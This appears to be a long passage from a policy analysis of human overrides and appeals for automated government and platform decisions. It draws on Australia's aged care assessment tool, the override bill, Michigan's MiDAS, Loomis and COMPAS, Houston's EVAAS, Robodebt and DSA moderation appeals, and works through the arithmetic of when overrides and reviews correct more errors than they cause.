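At the time of the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 requests for internal review and finished 181, of which 24, or 13%, led to a different decision. Later figures in Aged Care Guide show 92 decisions upheld, 132 changed, 215 requests withdrawn and 102 with no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions that were either upheld or changed. Only people unhappy with their result ask for a review, so neither percentage estimates the error rate across all applicants.

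Critics writing in Aged Care Insite argue that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound, though independent errors can also partly cancel out. Their better point is that no study has examined how well these assessments predict the services people later need.

### The bill and the January review route

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The Senate had already passed a similar bill, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, on 2 July. The Coalition, the Greens and Pocock supported it, and the Labor government opposed it. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result they believe underestimates a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would also have to explain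 how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could ask for a new assessment (HelloCare, 2026). The bill then stalled when Labor moved to shut down debate, according to Aged Care Insite.

The government preferred its own remedy. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised additional human intervention for contested results. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the algorithms set funding and priority, and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027. The January route is narrower than the Ombudsman's proposal, and if it opens only after someone has received a decision, it will be an appeal rather than an override.

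The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes training materials for an earlier, smaller change, under which delegates could send a completed assessment back for correction from 29 June 2026 and compare the old result with the new one. Previously, an assessor who noticed a mistake after finalising the form could not edit it. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change "a potential workaround".

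Letting assessors correct answers on the form fixes a real problem, because a wrong answer produces a wrong level however good the formula is. But it doesn't help a person whose answers are all correct and whose result is still plainly too low. It also tempts an assessor who believes a client needs level 5 to adjust a few borderline answers until the formula returns level 5. That would in effect be an override, but an auditor would see only a corrected form.

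### When an override helps

Letting assessors overrule the tool improves its results only if they fix more decisions than they spoil. The earlier calculation of whether human review pays for itself left out the spoiled ones. Let *e* be the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong outputs that officials correct (no longer the harm, as it was before), and *f* the share of right outputs that they make wrong. Overrides increase the number of correct decisions only if

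*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If an algorithm decides 1,000 cases with an error rate of 10%, it gets 100 wrong. Officials who catch 60% of these errors correct 60 decisions. If they also wrongly overrule 5% of the 900 correct decisions, they add 45 errors, for a net gain of 15 correct decisions. If they wrongly overrule 8%, they add 72 errors, which leaves 12 more wrong decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. The result also depends on the algorithm's error rate, so officials who improve one algorithm's decisions can make another's worse.

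| Algorithm's error rate | Errors corrected in 1,000 cases, if officials catch 60% | Share of right outputs they can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 30% | 180 | 25.7% |

When each output is either right or wrong, an equivalent test that is easier to apply is whether more than half of the overrides are right. In the first example officials made 105 overrides and 57% were right, so the overrides helped. In the second they made 132 and 45% were right, so the overrides made the results less accurate.

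Counting decisions treats every mistake as equally bad, and few are. If *B* is the benefit of correcting a wrong output and *C* is the harm of spoiling a right one, the condition becomes

*e* × *h* × *B* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *C*.

Suppose overrides can only raise a person's funding, as in the Senate bill, and that leaving someone without care they need is three times as harmful as funding care they don't. The officials who spoil 8% then do more good than harm, because the 60 mistakes they fix count for 180 (60 × 3) and the 72 they make count for 72 (72 × 1). The same is true for any ratio of harms above 1.2.

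A wrong override can also do more harm than wrongly following the algorithm. If a child-protection screener wrongly closes a case that the algorithm rates as dangerous, a child may be left with an abusive parent, so overrides that are right 57% of the time would be nowhere near good enough.

A fixed budget strengthens the department's case. If each step up costs A$8,000 a year, 72 needless increases use A$576,000 a year that could have paid for other people's care. Assessors have every reason to be generous to the client in front of them, and the people who miss out are harder to see. Anyone who wants the override back should estimate *f*, and the department should state *e*.

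### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared formulas with experts for more than 70 years. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that tested professional judgment against a simple statistical rule, on questions such as who would reoffend or do well in training. The rule matched or beat the professionals in nearly all of them. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues analyzed 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%.

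Experts lose to formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. Two assessors may weigh the same facts differently, as may one assessor on different days, whereas a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. The Australian department made a similar point about its old system.

Meehl also described when people should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare, so anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction. Meehl worried that professionals would treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

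Most of these studies compared a person working alone with a formula working alone, but an official with an override sees the output first and then decides whether to depart from it. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when people alone were worse. However, participants in an experiment often have only the information the AI has, so they have little chance to discover a relevant fact that it lacks.

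### What officials do when they can overrule

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test rating applicants for low-skilled service jobs as green, yellow or red. Once the firms used the test, new workers stayed in the job about 15% longer. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one, and those who did so more often, with similar applicants to choose from, ended up with workers who left sooner. Staying in a job is only one measure of a good hire, but the available output data showed no sign that these managers were choosing more productive workers instead. The researchers did not assign managers at random, so those who overruled the test more often may have differed in other ways too.

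Virginia gave judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent crimes and recommended keeping the lowest-risk quarter out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) that judges considered the score but often departed from it, and that the policy produced no detectable fall in imprisonment or reoffending. One consistent departure was that judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their scores considerably because young people reoffend more.

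If overrides are judged by reoffending, that leniency is a mistake. But many judges think young people are less to blame for what they do, and the score did not measure blame. Whether such an override counts towards *h* or *f* depends on what the decision is supposed to achieve, so someone has to settle that before counting overrides. The same disagreement exists in Australia, where the department judges the IAT by whether people with similar needs get similar funding, while the Ombudsman proposed allowing overrides in the best interests of an individual.

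Child-protection screeners have a better record. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores that staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

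They could do this because they knew things the score did not reflect. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. The finding doesn't show that they would also have outperformed a tool that was working properly.

In a later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have been 20% if staff had followed the score alone, compared with 9% when staff made the decisions. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean the decisions were more accurate, but in interviews staff described correcting for things they thought the tool got wrong.

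Officials can also widen such gaps. Kentucky began recommending release without a cash payment for defendants at low or moderate risk. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Two newer studies of bail reach opposite conclusions about judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, compared judges in one large American city. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to a single shocking fact in the file.

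*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, reports on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges received a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the assessment did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, but replacing the judges with it would have made the decisions worse.

Both results can be right, because the places and the algorithms differ. Together with the hotline studies, they suggest that overrides help when officials know a relevant fact that the algorithm lacks, and do harm when officials only reweigh facts it already uses. By that standard, there is a fairly good case for letting Australian assessors overrule the formula. An assessor may have spent hours with the applicant, and the formula uses nothing she writes in her own words. The case is weaker for the roughly 24% of assessments done by telephone, because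 the assessor has not seen the person or the home.

### Green's criticism and Article 14

Many governments require human oversight without checking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's output, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, since they defer to bad outputs and overrule good ones. The requirement then makes matters worse, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm on the promise that someone will oversee it, and shifts the blame to front-line staff when the algorithm fails.

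Green would move the burden to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before anyone approved it.

This criticism applies to the Australian bill as well as to the department. Parliament could restore the override, declare the problem solved, and leave a formula of unknown accuracy in place with assessors responsible for its mistakes. But the tool is already setting people's budgets, and rejecting the override would leave them with the same formula and no protection. Green's test is most useful before a launch. After a launch, a government can allow overrides immediately and collect the evidence while they are in use, as long as it is willing to change either the override or the formula in response.

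Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes tools that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, and the rules for these tools apply from December 2027.

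A European agency would struggle to reconcile a ban like Australia's with Article 14, if the article covered its tool. But the article might not protect a claimant whose case was decided by a formula too simple to count as AI. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the IAT as "a rules-based algorithm", although the regression equations in its third step presumably came from the trial data.

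Article 14 also requires less than Green wants. It calls for effective oversight but sets no level of *h* or *f* that counts as effective, so an agency could formally comply with trained, well-informed officials who spoil more decisions than they fix. Telling staff about automation bias is also unlikely to be enough, since wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists.

### Designing the override

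The assessor who met the applicant usually knows most about what the formula missed, but is also under the most pressure to be generous. The assessor could sensibly propose an override and a second official approve it, a role Australia's existing delegates could fill. Nobody paid by a company that would provide the extra care should have a say. Approval must be quick, since about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the Audit Office.

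Because 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, it may make sense to give officials with good records more freedom to overrule it, but an agency needs a lot of data to identify them. An official who was right in 12 of 20 overrides has a success rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%, so her true rate could be below 50%.

The grounds for overruling an algorithm should be in writing, which they were not in Idaho. They should require a fact, so "I think she needs more" is not enough, but "her daughter, who cooks for her, leaves in March" is. The official should be able to say which relevant fact the formula left out, or why the result would be unsafe given the facts it did include. Wrong answers on the form should be corrected rather than handled by an override.

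The Ombudsman's first ground, a clinically inappropriate result, fits this approach well if assessors must state the clinical reason. "Not in the person's best interests" is much wider, because more funding is nearly always in a person's interests. It could bring back the regional differences that led the government to remove discretion. A route for "exceptional circumstances" can be too narrow, because if thousands of people have motor neurone disease or a dying spouse, the department can say that none of them is exceptional.

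Officials should also have to meet a higher standard to cut someone's support than to raise it, and the person should get a chance to respond before the cut. Allowing officials only to raise support, as the Senate bill does, is simpler and protects claimants from hostile officials. But every mistaken override then costs money, so this approach needs a budget.

The log of each override should keep the algorithm's original output beside the official's replacement, with the ground for the change, the missing fact, the evidence for it, both officials' names and the time. Staff must never change the answers entered into the algorithm to get the result they want, because that destroys the evidence that the algorithm failed. A form that takes half an hour would push them to do that, so a category and two or three sentences should be enough.

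An agency can learn little about the quality of overrides by counting them. Australia's department planned to monitor how often assessment organisations used the override button, as part of managing their contracts, and a contractor monitored this way will tell its staff not to use it. The agency should instead have experts review random samples of both overridden and untouched cases, without telling them which results came from the formula and which from an official.

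Suppose officials override 800 of 10,000 outputs. The experts examine 200 of these and find that the official was right in 120, or 60%. They also examine 400 of the 9,200 outputs that officials did not override and find that 20, or 5%, are wrong. If every result is either right or wrong, the agency can estimate all three quantities.

| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 60% of 800 | 480 |
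| Right outputs spoiled | 40% of 800 | 320 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 5% of 9,200 | 460 |
| Error rate *e* | (480 + 460) ÷ 10,000 | 9.4% |
| Share corrected *h* | 480 ÷ 940 | 51% |
| Share spoiled *f* | 320 ÷ 9,060 | 3.5% |

The overrides add 160 correct decisions. The 95% interval for the officials' success rate is roughly 53% to 67%, so the agency can be fairly sure that the overrides do more good than harm. The 460 errors that officials missed are a bigger problem than the 320 correct decisions they spoiled, which suggests that staff are too reluctant to intervene. With eight funding levels, an official can also replace one wrong level with another, so the experts should record how far each result was from the right level.

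The agency should break these figures down by region and ethnic group to check whether officials override the algorithm more often for some people than for others. It should also read the reasons officials give. If 300 overrides mention a carer who is about to leave, the agency should add a question about carers to the formula. That would also help people whose assessors did not think to intervene.

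Expert panels can share the blind spots of the officials they check, so a trial that measured real outcomes would be better still. Australia could open its review route in randomly chosen regions first and compare falls, hospital admissions and moves into residential care there with those in regions still waiting. Making some regions wait a few months would be easier to justify than leaving the whole country without an override for more than a year.

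## Making an appeal able to change the decision

An official who can overrule an algorithm still has to notice that something is wrong. The affected person often notices first, because she knows whether she missed a payment or who cooks her meals. An appeal lets her tell what she knows to someone who can change the decision.

| What an appeal needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Notice of the decision | The person finds out when money goes missing |
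| Grounds the person can check | They can say the result is wrong but not where |
| A reviewer with power to change the result | The reviewer only confirms that staff followed the procedure |
| A deadline for the answer | The harm is done before the answer arrives |
| A pause on the consequences | The person wins the appeal after losing the house |
| Correction for everyone else affected | The deployer fixes one case and repeats the mistake in thousands |

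### Notice in Michigan's fraud cases

From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. When a claim did not match the wages an employer had reported, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could receive a default finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of a problem when their tax refund did not arrive.

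The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan. Lawyers who challenged the accusations found that the state could offer no evidence for them (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). By then some of the accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

The state eventually reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the two kinds of case, and MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the total.

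| Who made the fraud finding | Cases without an appeal | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

News reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases described in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Neither rate means that everyone whose case was reversed was entitled to the money. According to the state, most of them had received benefits they should not have, but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, the agency had wrongly assumed that people earned their quarterly wages during the weeks they claimed benefits. The investigators' record is also poor, although the system may have sent them a different mix of cases.

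Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making computer-only fraud findings in August 2015, and a later settlement of a federal lawsuit included the new practices, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency also refunded $20.8 million. A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began. It covered only about 3,000 people because the state's supreme court had limited the case to those from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). A time limit for appealing is reasonable, but it should start when the person actually learns of the decision and the reasons for it.

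### A secret score in sentencing

Notice is of limited use if the person can't check the grounds. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received Loomis's scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its ten-point scales. The judge cited these scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

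Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, kept its method secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate. Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *State v. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016). The court reasoned that although Loomis couldn't see how the tool weighed his answers, he could see the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, including how many times the police had arrested him (12). He had the same report as the judge and could argue that other facts made the scores misleading. The court also noted that the scores were only one factor among several, and that the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without them.

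The court did set some limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Each report must also carry five warnings:

- The method is secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
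- Its developer built it to help the corrections department after sentencing.

*State v. Loomis*, a 2017 comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that these warnings are unlikely to work. They don't indicate how strong the criticisms are, so a judge can't know whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it. A number can also anchor a judge's thinking despite a warning. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had trouble understanding COMPAS and "needed all the help it could get". The court had nevertheless refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

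Checking the answers helps a defendant spot a wrong arrest count, but it can't reveal a wrong weight. In the worked credit formula, an applicant could confirm that she had missed one payment without learning whether that lowered her score by 20 points or 200. The court's limits are also hard to reconcile with the sentence it upheld, since ruling out probation comes very close to deciding that someone goes to prison.

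### The Houston teachers

Ten months later, a federal court in Texas took a stricter view of a secret score. Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. Roughly, the model worked out how far a teacher's students had improved on standardised tests compared with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty:

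index = (students' growth − average growth) ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. A teacher at −2.01 was therefore in a lower category than one at −1.99, although the difference was meaningless. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. Judge Stephen Smith found in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. SAS kept its software secret even from the school district, which never audited the results. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

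The teachers had a right to a hearing, where they could present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. But nobody at the hearing could recalculate the score, and the judge thought it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would feel free to disregard the score. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would require paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score.

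Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them tested independently, and an appeal court held that this denied them a fair process. Smith did not think fairness required SAS to publish its code. In his view, if a public body could not offer a fair hearing because its algorithm was secret, it should drop the policy, and the company could keep the algorithm secret.

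The ruling gave teachers limited protection. Smith dismissed the claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teachers, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He decided only that the claim about unverifiable scores could go to trial, and the two sides settled before it did, in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and to pay $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs, according to the AFT, the national union.

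Smith described the score in *Loomis* as a "non-determinative factor", whereas Houston had made a low score a ground for dismissal. That difference explains how the two rulings can coexist, but it is strange that a teacher facing dismissal got more protection than a man facing prison. Deployers should not take *Loomis* to mean that they can keep any score secret by calling it one factor among many. Houston tried that argument, but its own targets for removing teachers with low scores contradicted it.

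### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme made people prove they did not owe money. It compared the income benefit recipients had declared with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt. But Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, so averaging gives wrong results when income varies.

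Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working to study and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, she can earn A$200 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar she earns above that.

| While she is claiming | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
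| Benefit she is due | A$500 | A$500 − 0.5 × A$800 = A$100 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | 13 × A$400 = A$5,200 |

She owes nothing, but the averaged figures produce a debt of A$5,200, and the scheme's 10% "recovery fee" would raise it to A$5,720. Deanna Amato, who brought a successful test case in 2019, was in a similar position, having worked full time for six months before claiming a student benefit. Uneven incomes like hers were common. Peter Whiteford's analysis for the royal commission, summarised on Austaxpolicy, found that at most 10% of recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, and for young people the figure was under 3%.

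Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's account of what happened when people tried to respond. The department asked for earnings details from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. It left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to force people online. Many letters went to old addresses, and the debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated. By late January 2017, the scheme had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through its online stage.

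Before Robodebt, officers had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for payroll records where necessary. The new scheme sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to find the records. The burden should have stayed with the department, which had legal powers to get information from employers, while a former café worker might find that the café had closed.

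The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and that officials later hid the scheme's weak legal basis. One of its 57 recommendations is that staff should not start or continue collecting a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows this. Without such a pause, people who are short of money may pay a false debt because they can't manage if their benefits are cut during the dispute.

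### Correcting the fault for everyone else

Some recipients appealed Robodebt decisions and won. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that a tribunal questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022. The tribunal accepted averaging in about 114 others. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that the method was unlawful. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, but it kept using averaging and didn't mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases.

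It could do this because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In May 2018, someone in the department recommended against challenging an adverse decision because this would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The appeals helped the people who brought them, but averaging continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A class action brought a further A$112 million in 2022. Lawyers reopened that settlement after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*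 (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. The average share comes to A$3,800. Fixed payments should reach people between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions with significant legal or policy implications, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can issue guidance that other members have to consider, and the tribunal can compel a department to attend. Kyrou, the president of the old tribunal, expected these measures together to prevent another Robodebt, but accepted that a department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do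 little about the structural causes of such schemes.

A deployer can apply a correction to other cases without a tribunal. After each successful appeal, staff should record whether the mistake came from one person's data or from a rule, data source or software version that other cases share. If the source was shared, they should search the logs for every affected case, recalculate those cases, and repay people without waiting for them to apply. The deployer must therefore keep the inputs and the version of the rule behind each decision. In Houston, correcting other cases would have meant rerunning the whole analysis, and the possibility that other scores would change was a reason to do so.

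### Why few reversals do not show few errors

A low number of successful appeals does not show that a system is accurate, though deployers often cite it as evidence. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims and 800 of the refusals are wrong. If claimants successfully appeal 40 of those 800, the agency overturns 0.4% of its refusals. It can truthfully report that 99.6% of its refusals stood, although 8% were wrong.

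The success rate of appeals can mislead in the opposite direction. If another 60 people appeal against correct refusals and lose, then 40 of the 100 appeals succeed, and a critic might conclude that the agency gets 40% of its refusals wrong. Even if the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the agency's error rate could be anywhere from 0.4%, if the other 9,900 refusals were all right, to 99.4%, if they were all wrong.

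To find out how many of the 9,900 unappealed refusals are wrong, the agency has to check a random sample of them, just as it would sample the outputs that officials did not override. If 31 out of 400 are wrong, it can estimate that roughly 770 of the 9,900 are wrong, which is close to the true figure of 760.

Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period Michigan reviewed, and another 62,784 never went to appeal. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have overturned only about 7% of the fraud findings, while the review found that at least 65% were wrong.

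People may not appeal because they never see the notice, assume the computer is right, can't spare the time or can't face the stress. The royal commission thought some Australians had undoubtedly paid Robodebts they did not owe, because they were in no practical or psychological position to disprove them.

### Removed posts and banned accounts

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains the largest appeal system for automated decisions. Article 17 requires a platform to provide a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account. According to the European Commission, the statement must be clear and specific and cite the law or term of service behind the decision. It must also describe the facts, disclose any use of automation and explain how to challenge the decision.

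Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds, and it cannot use software alone to decide complaints. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The process costs them little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but it cannot force the platform to comply. Small firms are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

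In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The blogger Kieran Maynard combined the largest platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025 and found that those disclosing outcomes had decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions, or 39%. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes.

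The 30% and 39% figures cover different sets of complaints, so the rise doesn't show that moderation got worse. For the reasons in the worked example, neither figure measures how many posts platforms wrongly remove, but both show that complaints are worth making. Far fewer people go on to an independent body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 cases, apparently in the first half of 2025. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube, including suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

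Losing an account can do far more harm than losing a post. In the summer of 2025, the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had banned after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. They lost years of photographs and messages, and some lost accounts their businesses depended on. Meta restored the accounts of three of them soon after journalists raised their cases with its press office. More than 100 others told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them too, and over 27,000 people signed a petition blaming automated moderation and a useless appeal process. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem.

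Nobody outside Meta can say how many of its bans are wrong, and people who contact a journalist are not a random sample. But the three restored accounts are strong evidence of a flaw in the appeal process. If a press inquiry can get a ban lifted within hours, the information needed to lift it was already available, and the ordinary appeal process failed to use it.

The DSA does not make platforms restore an account while the user appeals, which is clearly right when the user is suspected of child abuse. But a platform can limit the damage during the appeal by keeping the account's data, letting the owner download harmless files and telling customers that a page is temporarily unavailable. It should also have a trained person review the most serious accusations first, since a mistake there does the most harm. It should tell the user which post led to the ban or, if that would endanger someone,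 at least tell the independent body.

### Review rights in the UK, California and Colorado

Several governments have recently created rights to have a person review an automated decision, but only the UK's is fully in force. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Place | When the duties apply | What a person can get | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Since February 2026 | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result | Covers only significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |
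| California | From 1 January 2027 | A way to opt out of automated decisions, or an appeal to a person who can change the result | Covers businesses, not public agencies |
| Colorado | From 1 January 2027 | The data behind the decision, correction of mistakes and reconsideration | The detailed rules are still a draft |

The UK's rights come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and resemble the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR. California's privacy regulator finished its rules in 2025 and gave businesses until 2027 to comply. Companies there can often provide a human appeal instead of an opt-out. The reviewer must understand the system's output and have the authority to change the decision.

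Colorado published draft rules for its new act on 6 October 2026. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed that month. Thornhill argues that naming a category of data is not enough to support an appeal. A job applicant who is told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the applicant is told that the job required twelve months of experience and the record showed four, they can check the record or argue that the employer misapplied the rule. Thornhill also wants Colorado to protect people from avoidable harm during a review and to require a record of what the reviewer considered.

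The California rules would not have helped the people MiDAS accused, because they don't cover state agencies. The UK rules do cover public bodies, but neither set requires deployers to pause the consequences of a decision during an appeal, or to reopen other people's cases when one appeal reveals a fault that also affected them.

### Cost and abuse

Appeals cost money, but they direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. In the example of 10,000 refusals, suppose each review costs €50. Reviewing the 100 appeals costs €5,000 and corrects 40 errors, or €125 per error. Reviewing 100 refusals at random would cost the same but find only about eight errors, at €625 each. Random checks are still necessary because they can reveal faults that affect the 760 people who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

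In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court said that the process a person is due depends on what they stand to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. On that basis it let the government stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

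Robodebt shows the danger of counting only the cost of appeals. The government expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and removing staff from the process was essential to those savings. The scheme has cost more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily. Much of that is money the government should never have collected, so not all of it was waste, but the legal and administrative costs would have paid for many reviews.

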